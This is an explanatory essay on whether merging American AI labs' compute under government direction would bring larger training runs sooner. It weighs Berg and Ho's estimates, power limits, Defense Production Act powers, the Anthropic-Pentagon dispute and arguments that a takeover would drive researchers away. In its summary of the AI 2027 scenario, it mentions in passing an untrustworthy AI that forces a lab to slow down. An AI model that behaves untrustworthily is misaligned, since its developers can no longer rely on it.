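# Would pooling AI labs' compute under state direction bring larger training runs sooner?

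## What pooling means and how compute becomes a training run

The largest American AI developers, known as the frontier labs, make the most capable models. They are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Each trains its models on a separate stock of chips, some owned and some rented. Compute, one of the main things they compete for, means both the computing power of AI chips and the total number of operations the chips perform. Pooling means putting several firms' compute under one program that decides how to use it. State direction means government power over that program, which could come through ownership (nationalization), a legal order or a contract.

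Some analysts think that a government that pooled the labs' compute could train much larger models well before any single company could. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a national project that merged private chips and spent on the scale of the Apollo program could speed up the growth of training runs by about two years. Merging the chips without extra spending would speed it up by about one year. They were neither predicting nor recommending such a project. Others expect a takeover to backfire. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who reports having spent a few years on the technical side of such a lab, imagines a government winning control of a company that has by then lost its lead.

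If Berg and Ho are right, a single political decision to pool compute could bring more powerful AI a year or more sooner. Forecasts that only extend the companies' own trends would miss this, and people preparing for such systems would have that much less time. If jhallard is right, the same decision would delay more powerful AI, at least in the United States.

### From chips to a training run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Engineers give the size of a training run as its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip as FLOP per second. Four quantities connect the two:

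run size = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because hardware breaks.

Take 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that became the industry's standard in 2023 and 2024. Each has a theoretical speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. At 40% utilization, that gives

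100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Berg and Ho put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so this run would be about 16 times larger. It would come close to xAI's Grok 3, which they put at around 4 × 10^26 FLOP and treated as the largest run up to mid-2025. They thought a national project could manage a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the size of Grok 3's.

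Since the four terms multiply, doubling any of them doubles the size of the run. Pooling increases the number of chips. A single lab can also get a bigger run by training for longer, but that delays the model and ties up the chips. Speed rises with new generations of chips and with less precise number formats. Berg and Ho assume that a national project would train in an 8-bit format, which doubles the FLOP per second of the same hardware. A merger could lower utilization, because chips of different makes in distant buildings may spend more time waiting for one another.

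The labs do not all use Nvidia's H100. Google designs its own AI chips, and Nvidia has released faster ones since the H100. Analysts therefore count chips in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's speed relative to one H100, so a chip 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5 H100s.

### What the chips do the rest of the time

In the worked example, every chip runs the same job for 100 days. No lab operates like that, and the gap between the compute a lab has and the compute it uses for its largest run matters a good deal to the argument over pooling.

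The job in the example is a final run, the large training run that produces a model meant for use. A long series of trials precedes it. jhallard describes labs training a series of smaller models, checking that the results follow a trend line, and then trusting that the trend will hold at a size nobody has tried. Sometimes an experiment works for reasons no one can explain, or an ordinary-looking run disappoints and the staff must find out why. Experiment compute is the compute used for these trial runs and related research, which determine how the final run is done. Part of it goes to what Berg and Ho call "derisking runs", which labs use to find problems before committing to full size. These take time, and some must happen in sequence. Berg and Ho suspect that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train, and much more human effort, than expected. It also makes them less sure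 of their own estimate, since a project that suddenly had a hundred times the chips would still have to work up through smaller runs.

The remaining use is inference, which means running a trained model. Labs do this for customers, as when a chatbot answers a question, and for their own research, for example to write code. Inference for customers brings in revenue, and jhallard points out that it also brings in data for training the next model. A program that took chips away from customers to enlarge a final run would therefore give up some of both.

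### Why run size has mattered

For more than a decade, developers have found that larger training runs yield more capable models. The improvement is regular enough to plan around. As compute grows, along with model size and the amount of data, the model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve. Governments have also used run size as a rough marker of capability. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until the order was reversed in January 2025. The run in the worked example would have used more than three times that much compute.

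The marker is rough, though. A lower prediction error does not correspond neatly to particular skills, and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cautions that the relationship between training compute and performance is not well understood. Since 2024, labs have also improved performance a lot by letting models work longer on a problem before answering, which uses inference compute and does not require a larger final run.

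Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a new technique halves the compute a given capability needs, a run of the same size has twice the effective compute. Hastings-Woodhouse considers effective compute a better proxy for capability than compute alone. Under the labs' safety rules, as she summarized them in 2025, OpenAI was to retest a model at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

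Much of the argument about pooling is about this product. Suppose a merger gives one program four times the compute of the largest lab, but the upheaval prevents an advance in methods that would have doubled efficiency. The program's effective compute is then only twice what the lab would have had. If the lost advance would have quadrupled efficiency, the merger gains nothing. These numbers are invented, but disagreement about such losses is often why people who agree on how many chips there are disagree about whether merging them would speed things up.

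### How a state could direct the pool

A government could get control of compute in several ways, which differ in how soon chips would change hands. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out the main ones for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers a national AI project likely and much too dangerous. The government could nationalize the developers, build its own project, enter a public-private partnership, or pick one developer as its champion. Ownership would give it the most complete control. A partnership would rely more on inducements, and Barnett and Scher list some that might bring companies in: money, extra compute and data, help with security, less bureaucracy, and an appeal to patriotism.

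The strongest tool short of ownership is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defense. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of all others, compel companies to accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities".

A data center is, on a plain reading, a facility, so the president might be able to order its owner to devote the machines to a national project. It is unclear how well such an order would stand up in court. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that agencies routinely use the power to put their orders ahead of others, while the powers to compel contracts and allocate goods are largely untested. Presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and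 aluminum. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material in question is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market.

The Act probably does not let the government take the machines, because Congress let its power to requisition property lapse in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes. Berg and Ho assume that the government can requisition resources, and they rely on this for the power plants their giant data center would need. Without requisition, the government is left with allocation, under which a company would keep its data center but no longer decide whose work runs there.

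Rozenshtein, writing about a different dispute, also says the government's case is stronger when it demands something a company already sells. The regulations let companies refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. By this reasoning, the government could more easily defend an order for computing time to a cloud company, which rents out chips, than one to a lab that keeps its chips for its own models.

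The government could also give one project first claim on the new chips that Nvidia and other chipmakers produce, without taking over existing data centers or nationalizing a lab. The project's rivals would soon be unable to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Act's powers over contracts and distribution might allow a government project to monopolize the compute that frontier training requires, which would effectively ban such runs anywhere else. She adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

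jhallard estimates that a government could turn existing data centers over to a favored lab within weeks, if the lab could get them working, whereas chip orders take months or years. Priority in chip sales would therefore give a national project very little extra compute at first. The government might also steer compute to the project through pressure, without a formal order. jhallard imagines officials pressing suppliers to change their delivery schedules, or guaranteeing a struggling lab's loans in return for seats on its board.

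### What the US government has done so far

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work. The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The Department of Energy made the same comparison in 2025, and Berg and Ho cite both as signs that a national project was becoming more likely.

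The government's hardest push against a frontier lab came in February 2026, over how the military could use the lab's model. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Amodei refused. Lawfare reported that the administration then apparently dropped the threat and moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a company from its work. The courts therefore did not have to decide how far the Act applies to AI.

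Anthropic and the Pentagon have been arguing about the supply chain risk label ever since. Hegseth had applied it under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety, and blocked an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive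 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant one.

The Defense Production Act is close to expiring. Most of its powers were due to end on September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding law signed in early September runs only to December 11 (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*) and also extends the Act (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*). In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 and limit the Title I powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit might not stop a president set on pooling compute, since the president declares national emergencies.

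As of early December 2026, the US government has not merged the labs' compute by any of these routes. President Trump said in June that the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026), but a shareholder does not necessarily decide what a company's chips run. Outright nationalization is still only a proposal from writers such as Ackerman (2026), who called for it at the end of October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

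## The case that pooling brings larger runs sooner

If one program controlled all the frontier labs' chips, the largest possible training run would grow at once, without any new chips or ideas. Berg and Ho tried to estimate how much it would grow. They assume the money and political support are there and ask what the hardware would allow.

### From Apollo's budget to a training run

At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA's share at the height of Apollo was about 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the Apollo figure and suppose the government spends that much each year for three years.

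They assume that 80% of the money goes on hardware. In the first year a dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format, which works out at about $45,000 for the equivalent of an H100. After that, chips improve by 30% per dollar each year, so three years of purchases are worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times the first year's. The project trains in the 8-bit format, hence the factor of 2 below, and runs everything for 100 days at 40% utilization:

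0.8 × 3.99 × (244 × 10^9) × (2.2 × 10^10) × 2 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

That would take about 17 million H100-equivalents.

They also made an estimate from chip sales instead of a budget. Judging by Nvidia's revenue, the US had about $99 billion worth of AI hardware in mid-2025, after depreciation. This leaves out Google's own chips, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. If sales stayed on trend, American buyers would add an average of about $230 billion worth a year, and the country would have around 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

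Berg and Ho estimate that a 100-day run on all of these chips would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which looks too high. With the 40% utilization and 8-bit format they assume in their budget calculation, 27 million H100-equivalents would perform about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP. Reaching 3 × 10^29 would require nearly 65% utilization. This makes little difference to their conclusion, since their headline figure is 2 × 10^29.

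### Where the second year comes from

In an earlier report, Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, when they would be roughly this large. A national project would reach that size by the end of 2027, which is the basis for the claim that it would save about two years.

The claim that consolidation alone would save about one year has much less support. It rests on a footnote in which Berg and Ho say that merging the country's compute would give the largest project four to five times the compute it would otherwise have. If training runs grow fourfold a year, that saves about a year. They don't show how they got this multiple, but it is roughly compatible with a later estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied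 labs together probably used less than half.

The calculation from chip sales includes no government money, yet it gives a run at least as large as the calculation from the budget, so the Apollo money does not seem to explain the other year. American companies were already on course to spend about as much on AI hardware as an Apollo-sized program would. They have since gone well past that level. By May 2026, worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year.

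The two claims differ mostly in how the program uses its chips. For the one-year claim, Berg and Ho assume that it devotes the same share of them to its largest run as a lab does now, and that it can't get electricity any faster. For the two-year claim, they assume that every chip in the pool works on a single job for 100 days, with enough power at one site to run them all. That would mean stopping all experiments and turning away all customers for more than three months. The one-year claim is therefore safer, even though they give it only a sentence and a footnote.

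### Is 7.4 gigawatts enough?

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power. New York City uses 5.7 GW on average, and the largest nuclear plant in the world can produce 7.1 GW. They assume all the chips are at one site because that is the hardest case to supply with power.

Power plants of more than 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build. But power companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, much of it for data centers, and the authors think a national project could gather enough of this in one place. The generating capacity might cost only about $8 billion, so the project could afford to pay extra for speed, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. The government could also expand a site that developers had already started, at Abilene in Texas or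 Homer City in Pennsylvania, and requisition power from nearby plants, though the Act probably no longer allows such requisitioning. The authors conclude that chips would run short before power did.

Another estimate from 2025 is far less generous. A 10 GW run could reach about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* At that rate, 7.4 GW would support a run of about 3.7 × 10^28, less than a fifth of the size that Berg and Ho expect. The 10 GW design spreads the work over 23 sites, but this explains almost none of the gap, since it lengthens the run by 5% at most. The gap comes from four assumptions:

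| Assumption | Berg and Ho | Epoch AI, 10 GW run | Effect on FLOP per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the servers' rated power that counts | 40% | 100% | 2.5 times |
| Extra power for cooling, networking and so on | 10% | 49% | 1.35 times |
| Utilization during the run | 40% | 30% | 1.33 times |
| Rated server power per H100-equivalent | about 620 watts | about 730 watts | 1.2 times |

Multiplied together, these come to a factor of a little over five.

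Half of that factor is in the top row. Berg and Ho rightly apply utilization to the arithmetic the chips do, but they also apply it to the electricity the chips draw, as if a chip working at 40% of its theoretical speed used 40% of its rated power. Real servers don't behave like this. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered an eight-chip H100 server rated at 10.2 kilowatts, the same rating Berg and Ho start from. It drew 1.9 kilowatts when idle and typically 7.9 while training a language model. In a stress test that pushed every part of the machine as hard as possible, it drew only about 8.4.

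That was a single server, and large runs need thousands working together. But Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, added data from benchmark runs on up to 64 servers and found much the same. Even the most demanding jobs averaged no more than 76% of rated power. A chip can be busy nearly all the time and still do less than half its theoretical maximum of arithmetic, since moving data uses power too.

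If 76% replaces 40%, the 7.4 GW becomes about 14 GW. A rough check also suggests a figure above 7.4 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the 15 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by early 2026 need over 10 GW. At that ratio, 27 million would need about 18 GW, though this is probably somewhat high for a 2027 stock because newer chips do more per watt.

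The other rows are harder to judge. Berg and Ho may well be right about cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a rule of thumb that a data center draws roughly twice its chips' rated power. For a 700-watt H100 that means 1,400 watts, the same figure Berg and Ho have before they apply the 40%. Utilization of either 30% or 40% is within the range of past runs.

The power problem is about twice as large as Berg and Ho thought, and perhaps larger. Even all the new gas-fired capacity they point to would not cover 14 GW. To make up the difference, the Abilene site would need about 7% of Texas's generating capacity on top of what developers already plan there, compared with the 2% or so that Berg and Ho calculated. Homer City would need about 20% of Pennsylvania's, compared with their 6%. A government could conceivably do this, but the effect in Pennsylvania would be noticeable.

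If the project got only 7.4 GW, it could still train a model with about 10^29 FLOP, roughly 250 times the compute used to train Grok 3. That shortfall from the full run would cut the two-year gain by roughly half a year. Under all of the more cautious assumptions behind the 10 GW estimate, it would cut the gain by more than a year. Using several sites would make the power easier to find.

### What else could make the run smaller or larger

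Berg and Ho acknowledge that a government might start such a project only in a crisis, most likely a war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Nvidia might then be unable to deliver the hardware that the whole estimate depends on. Berg and Ho also acknowledge ignoring how so much buying would affect prices. That effect may be considerable. The Epoch AI analysis of lab compute attributes a rise of about 30% in chip rental prices in 2026 mainly to demand from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. A project that took over existing chips would avoid some of the effect on prices, but would still face it for the chips it had to buy.

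Training data could also limit a run, though Berg and Ho don't discuss it. The earlier Epoch AI report estimated that the data available by 2030 would support a run of between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 is near the bottom of that range, but it would need the data by 2027. In Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run, the model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the whole indexed web has about 500 trillion words of unique text. In practice, developers would probably use much of the compute to generate artificial training data, or to have the model practice on tasks and learn from its results.

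They were probably too cautious about the number of chips. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, after a year in which the world's stock tripled. According to Epoch AI, five American cloud companies then owned 71% of all AI compute, or around 14 million H100-equivalents. Not all of those chips are in the United States, but one more doubling would take the total past 27 million, and two years were left. A larger pool would allow a larger run, but the project would have to find more than 14 GW of power to use all of it at once.

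### Pooling in a scenario of 2027

Pooling also appears in AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By August 2027 it has 20% of the world's AI compute. All American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. In case the American lead comes under threat, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50%.

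For most of the story this is only a contingency plan. Six months earlier, the president considered nationalizing OpenBrain but decided against it after tech leaders warned him that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain slows down to deal with an untrustworthy AI, and the government combines the leading projects to give the company more resources.

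Raising OpenBrain's share from 20% to 50% multiplies its compute by 2.5, well short of the factor of four to five that Berg and Ho expect. One reason is that OpenBrain starts with a bigger share than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so there is less left to add.

The extra chips would also be used for experiments. In AI 2027, OpenBrain no longer starts huge new training runs by June 2027 and trains its existing models almost continuously. AI systems do most of its research and think of experiments faster than the company can run them, so a merger would help mainly by letting them run more experiments. If AI research works that way by the time a government acts, asking how large a run the pool could support may miss most of the benefit.

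In the story, China's leaders pool compute earlier and more completely. In mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, they begin to nationalize AI research. Over the next year, the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent, the leading Chinese lab, and share their methods, data and chips. More than 80% of the country's new AI chips go to a giant data center at the Tianwan nuclear plant. By August 2027, DeepCent is using almost all of China's AI compute.

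DeepCent starts out about six months behind OpenBrain and ends up two months behind. This isn't clear evidence for pooling, because in February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's best models. Even with the stolen model and the merger, DeepCent moves at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has much less compute. All of China's compute combined is only a seventh of what American companies have.

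None of this is evidence that pooling works. AI 2027 chose these percentages for a story. It drew on trends and about 25 tabletop exercises but did not calculate what a merger would achieve, and it warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, when most of these events take place. The scenario does show that people who forecast AI for a living find such a merger plausible and expect its effect to depend heavily on how much compute there is to merge.

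### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The idea of a government project was already familiar by then, largely because of Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought labs and cloud companies would probably form a joint venture and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He did not expect the government to employ the researchers directly.

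He argued mainly that no startup could protect its models from Chinese spies, that a private chief executive should not control something so powerful, and that competing companies would cut corners on safety. Larger training runs were a lesser reason, though he did want the United States and its allies to bring their best scientists together and "use every GPU we can find" to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals. He never estimated how much time this would save.

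Another chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, has private companies doing most of the scaling without help. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to reach about 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 GW by around 2028 if the trend continued. He suggested that it might take "a national consortium" only for the cluster after that, with 100 million H100-equivalents and 100 GW in about 2030. He thought companies were willing enough to spend, and that the hard part would be finding power and getting permits. If so, a government could help larger runs most by making power plants easier to build, which wouldn't require merging any labs.

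He also expected the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. In 1939, after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, officials set up a committee on uranium that at first did very little, and Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his research. The physicist Leo Szilard believed that the government's slowness delayed the bomb by at least a year. A delay that long would cancel everything that Berg and Ho expect from consolidation alone.

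## The case that a takeover would slow progress

Aschenbrenner worried that the government would start too late. jhallard worries about what happens after it starts, because he thinks a lab's lead depends on people who can quit or stop trying so hard. He illustrates this with a fictional sequel to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and calls the scenario a thought experiment, not a prediction.

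### How a lab could lose its lead

The government first asks for and gets an existing Claude model with some contract restrictions removed. Within three months that model is no longer among the best, and within a year it may be worse than what capable hobbyists run at home. So officials ask for the newest model. Anthropic's training makes this one refuse some military requests, and a new contract can't change that. After a court fight, the government forces Anthropic to retrain the model to remove the refusals.

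At this point work slows, though nobody announces it. Staff go home earlier, write to each other more formally and keep records to protect themselves. Retraining the model takes twice as long as it should. Over the next month three or four important people quit. The first to leave are probably senior alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended and whose work the order overrode. Managers have to reorganize the teams and newcomers have to learn fragile systems that the people who quit understood, which also delays projects unrelated to the Pentagon.

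According to jhallard, the labs are valued at about 25 times their revenue and have promised to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing on the assumption that investors will keep funding them. If investors started to think that the government might take a lab's technology, its valuation would fall and its promises would look hard to keep. The government couldn't let the lab fail, because the big cloud companies are counting on those purchases, so it would guarantee the lab's loans. In return it would get board seats, regular reports and more classified work, all of which would slow the lab further. Staff whose shares had lost value would start to leave, customers would follow, and the government would end up controlling a company that others had overtaken.

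The story fits the takeover of one lab better than a merger of all of them. In it, disaffected staff and customers can go to American rivals, but a complete merger would leave no such rivals. Researchers could still retire, move abroad or join a small company, but few foreign labs or small companies could offer them comparable chips. A complete merger might therefore lose fewer people than a partial one. But it might not get their best work. As jhallard writes of a government-installed management, "you can’t force a researcher to show up and sprint 80 hours a week".

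### What pressure did to Anthropic

The government put pressure on Anthropic in 2026, which tested the early part of this chain. After the threats and the blacklisting, it issued an order on June 12, three days after the company released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, according to a company notice reposted by Willison (2026).

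Anthropic stayed at the frontier despite all of this. In early August, *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gave the two highest scores on the firm's general index to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, just ahead of OpenAI's best model.

This offers only modest reassurance to anyone planning a takeover. The government never ran Anthropic or made its staff retrain a model, and the slowdown jhallard describes begins with the retraining. The public fight with the Pentagon may even have made employees more loyal to the company.

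There is little sign of the financial trouble either, so the bailout and the decline after it are still conjecture. In February Anthropic was planning to go public at a valuation of $350 billion, according to the newsletter ExoBrain (2026). The German broadcaster DW described the June order as potentially a major setback to that plan. But Epoch AI named Anthropic's demand for computing as one of the two main causes of the rise in chip rental prices in 2026, which would be surprising if the company were running short of funds.

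### Nine hundred signatures

jhallard's chain depends heavily on a few people leaving, and the events of February 2026 gave staff at other labs a reason to consider it. Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the Pentagon the same two uses that Anthropic had refused it. It had more than 200 signatures when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported it on February 27. By March 10 it had nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, with similar demands, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* relates.

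Far fewer people seem to have quit. Fortune named one, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI. She was a senior loss, but she was not an alignment researcher like the one in jhallard's story.

Google then signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and around a thousand had signed by early May, but the company went ahead. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that the contract obliges Google to remove technical safeguards if they stop the government from doing something lawful. The government forces something close to this on Anthropic in jhallard's story, but Google agreed to it.

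Google staff had much more success in 2018, when thousands of them petitioned against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the military. Several resigned, and Google chose not to renew the contract. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that a similar campaign would be harder now because layoffs have weakened tech workers' bargaining position and Google has closed many of the internal mailing lists that people used for organizing.

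The evidence on departures mostly goes against jhallard, at least for the sort of pressure the government has used so far, but it doesn't refute him. His argument requires only three or four people to leave, and people often leave without saying why. Employees may also find a contract that some colleagues carry out much easier to accept than a new employer. On the other hand, those who signed the February letter objected to two uses of AI, and many of them might be willing to work for the government on something else.

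### Knowledge that a government can't seize

Losing three or four people could hurt a company with thousands of employees. jhallard's explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. A government can take over chips, datasets and trained models, but not a researcher's sense of which surprising result in a small experiment will hold up in a run a hundred times larger. jhallard guesses that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th, so the labs evidently think a few people matter enormously.

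The labs' core researchers can leave easily. California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, and jhallard reports that a surprising share of these researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Some have given up money for a cause before. OpenAI attracted leading researchers when it was a nonprofit that could offer them little financial upside, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety.

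jhallard's main evidence that talent is hard to reassemble is Meta. In June 2025, after a disappointing year, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new Superintelligence Lab and hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with pay packages that ran to tens of millions of dollars. When jhallard wrote, early in 2026, Meta still had not caught up. He took this as a sign that a top team is more than a collection of expensive people.

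Meta has since caught up. In April 2026, the first model from its new lab ranked fourth in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). In August, Meta tied for third among American labs. In October, it released Muse Wonder, and Forlini (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that the new models beat OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in areas such as coding and memory. One testing company ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks.

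Meta's example weakens jhallard's argument, since it shows that an organization with enough money can hire people away from its rivals, build a team around them and reach the frontier. But Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of the company's "ground-up overhaul" to fourteen months before the release. Berg and Ho expect a merger without extra spending to save about a year. A national program that had to rebuild its teams as thoroughly as Meta did could lose that entire year.

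A merger would probably start from a better position than Meta did, because it would inherit several teams that already work. It might also find hiring harder, since Meta's recruits chose to join and civil-service pay is far below what Meta offered them. The joint venture of private contractors that Aschenbrenner imagined would avoid the pay limits, but researchers might still be reluctant to join. No one can say how much of Meta's recovery came from its people, because the company also planned $145 billion of capital spending for 2026, about twice as much as the year before, and trained Muse Wonder at a new gigawatt-scale data center.

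### Foreign researchers and security clearances

All 11 researchers whom Zuckerberg named for his new lab were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Other American labs also depend on foreign-born staff. Some of these people have become citizens, but many work on visas, and a government program could unintentionally do the most damage here.

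Secret work requires a security clearance, and normally only US citizens can get one. If a national program classified its most advanced models to protect them from spies, it might have to exclude some of the people who built them. jhallard adds that officials could steer researchers toward favored labs by granting those labs exceptions to visa and clearance rules. He thinks threatening foreign researchers' right to work could harm the industry more than seizing its data centers would.

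The June order gave a glimpse of what a takeover would be like. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that if the rule applied to every lab, developing frontier models might become unprofitable or even illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* that the order had already made it much harder for the top companies to recruit abroad. He also thought the government could not run the companies effectively if it nationalized them, but his only argument was that regulators are generally unsuited to "an era of radical innovation".

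The order lasted 18 days, and no one has shown that Anthropic lost any foreign staff because of it. The people it affected could still use older models. A permanent rule would do more harm. By jhallard's account, most of the daily work at a frontier lab is software development, which goes faster with better models, so a researcher who can't use the lab's best model falls behind colleagues who can. He notes that even xAI's programmers were using Claude until Anthropic cut them off.

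The law permits options between admitting everyone and excluding all foreigners. In June the government required a license for foreign nationals' access, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for checking them individually. How much talent a national program lost would depend a good deal on whether it had such a system ready on the first day.

### How much would the bureaucracy cost?

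Clearances also slow down citizens. Background checks have typically taken months, although the agency in charge of them says AI is cutting that to hours (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, June 2026). Once people are cleared, a secret program usually divides the work into compartments and tells each person only what their own task requires. That could make it harder for a lab to work out why a large training run went wrong, because the cause might be in the data, the chips, the code or the method, and the people looking for it need to be able to ask about all four.

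jhallard predicts that a lab under these conditions would develop models at the speed of Lockheed Martin. He is also concerned about what the government would reward. Officials can see benchmark scores, audit records and a willingness to sign contracts. They can't easily see how quickly a team turns an idea into a better model, or guess who will be ahead in six months. Defense contractors often win work because of where their factories are or which members of Congress support them, and AI labs might learn to compete in the same way.

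Even if the labs merged willingly, the combined program could be badly managed. Its managers would decide which experiments get chips, whom to promote and when to abandon a failing run, and the effects of those decisions accumulate over a year. When there are several companies, the best-managed one can pull ahead, whereas progress in a single program depends on how well that program is managed.

There is no good estimate of how long all this would delay a frontier model, because no frontier lab has worked under such rules. In the closest thing to a trial, which began only recently, the National Security Agency is considering rules that could require clearances for AI research on cryptography and give the agency a first look at the findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused such work, according to a Reuters report summarized in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). If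 they paused because of the possible rules, the prospect of clearances has halted a line of research at three labs before any requirement took effect.

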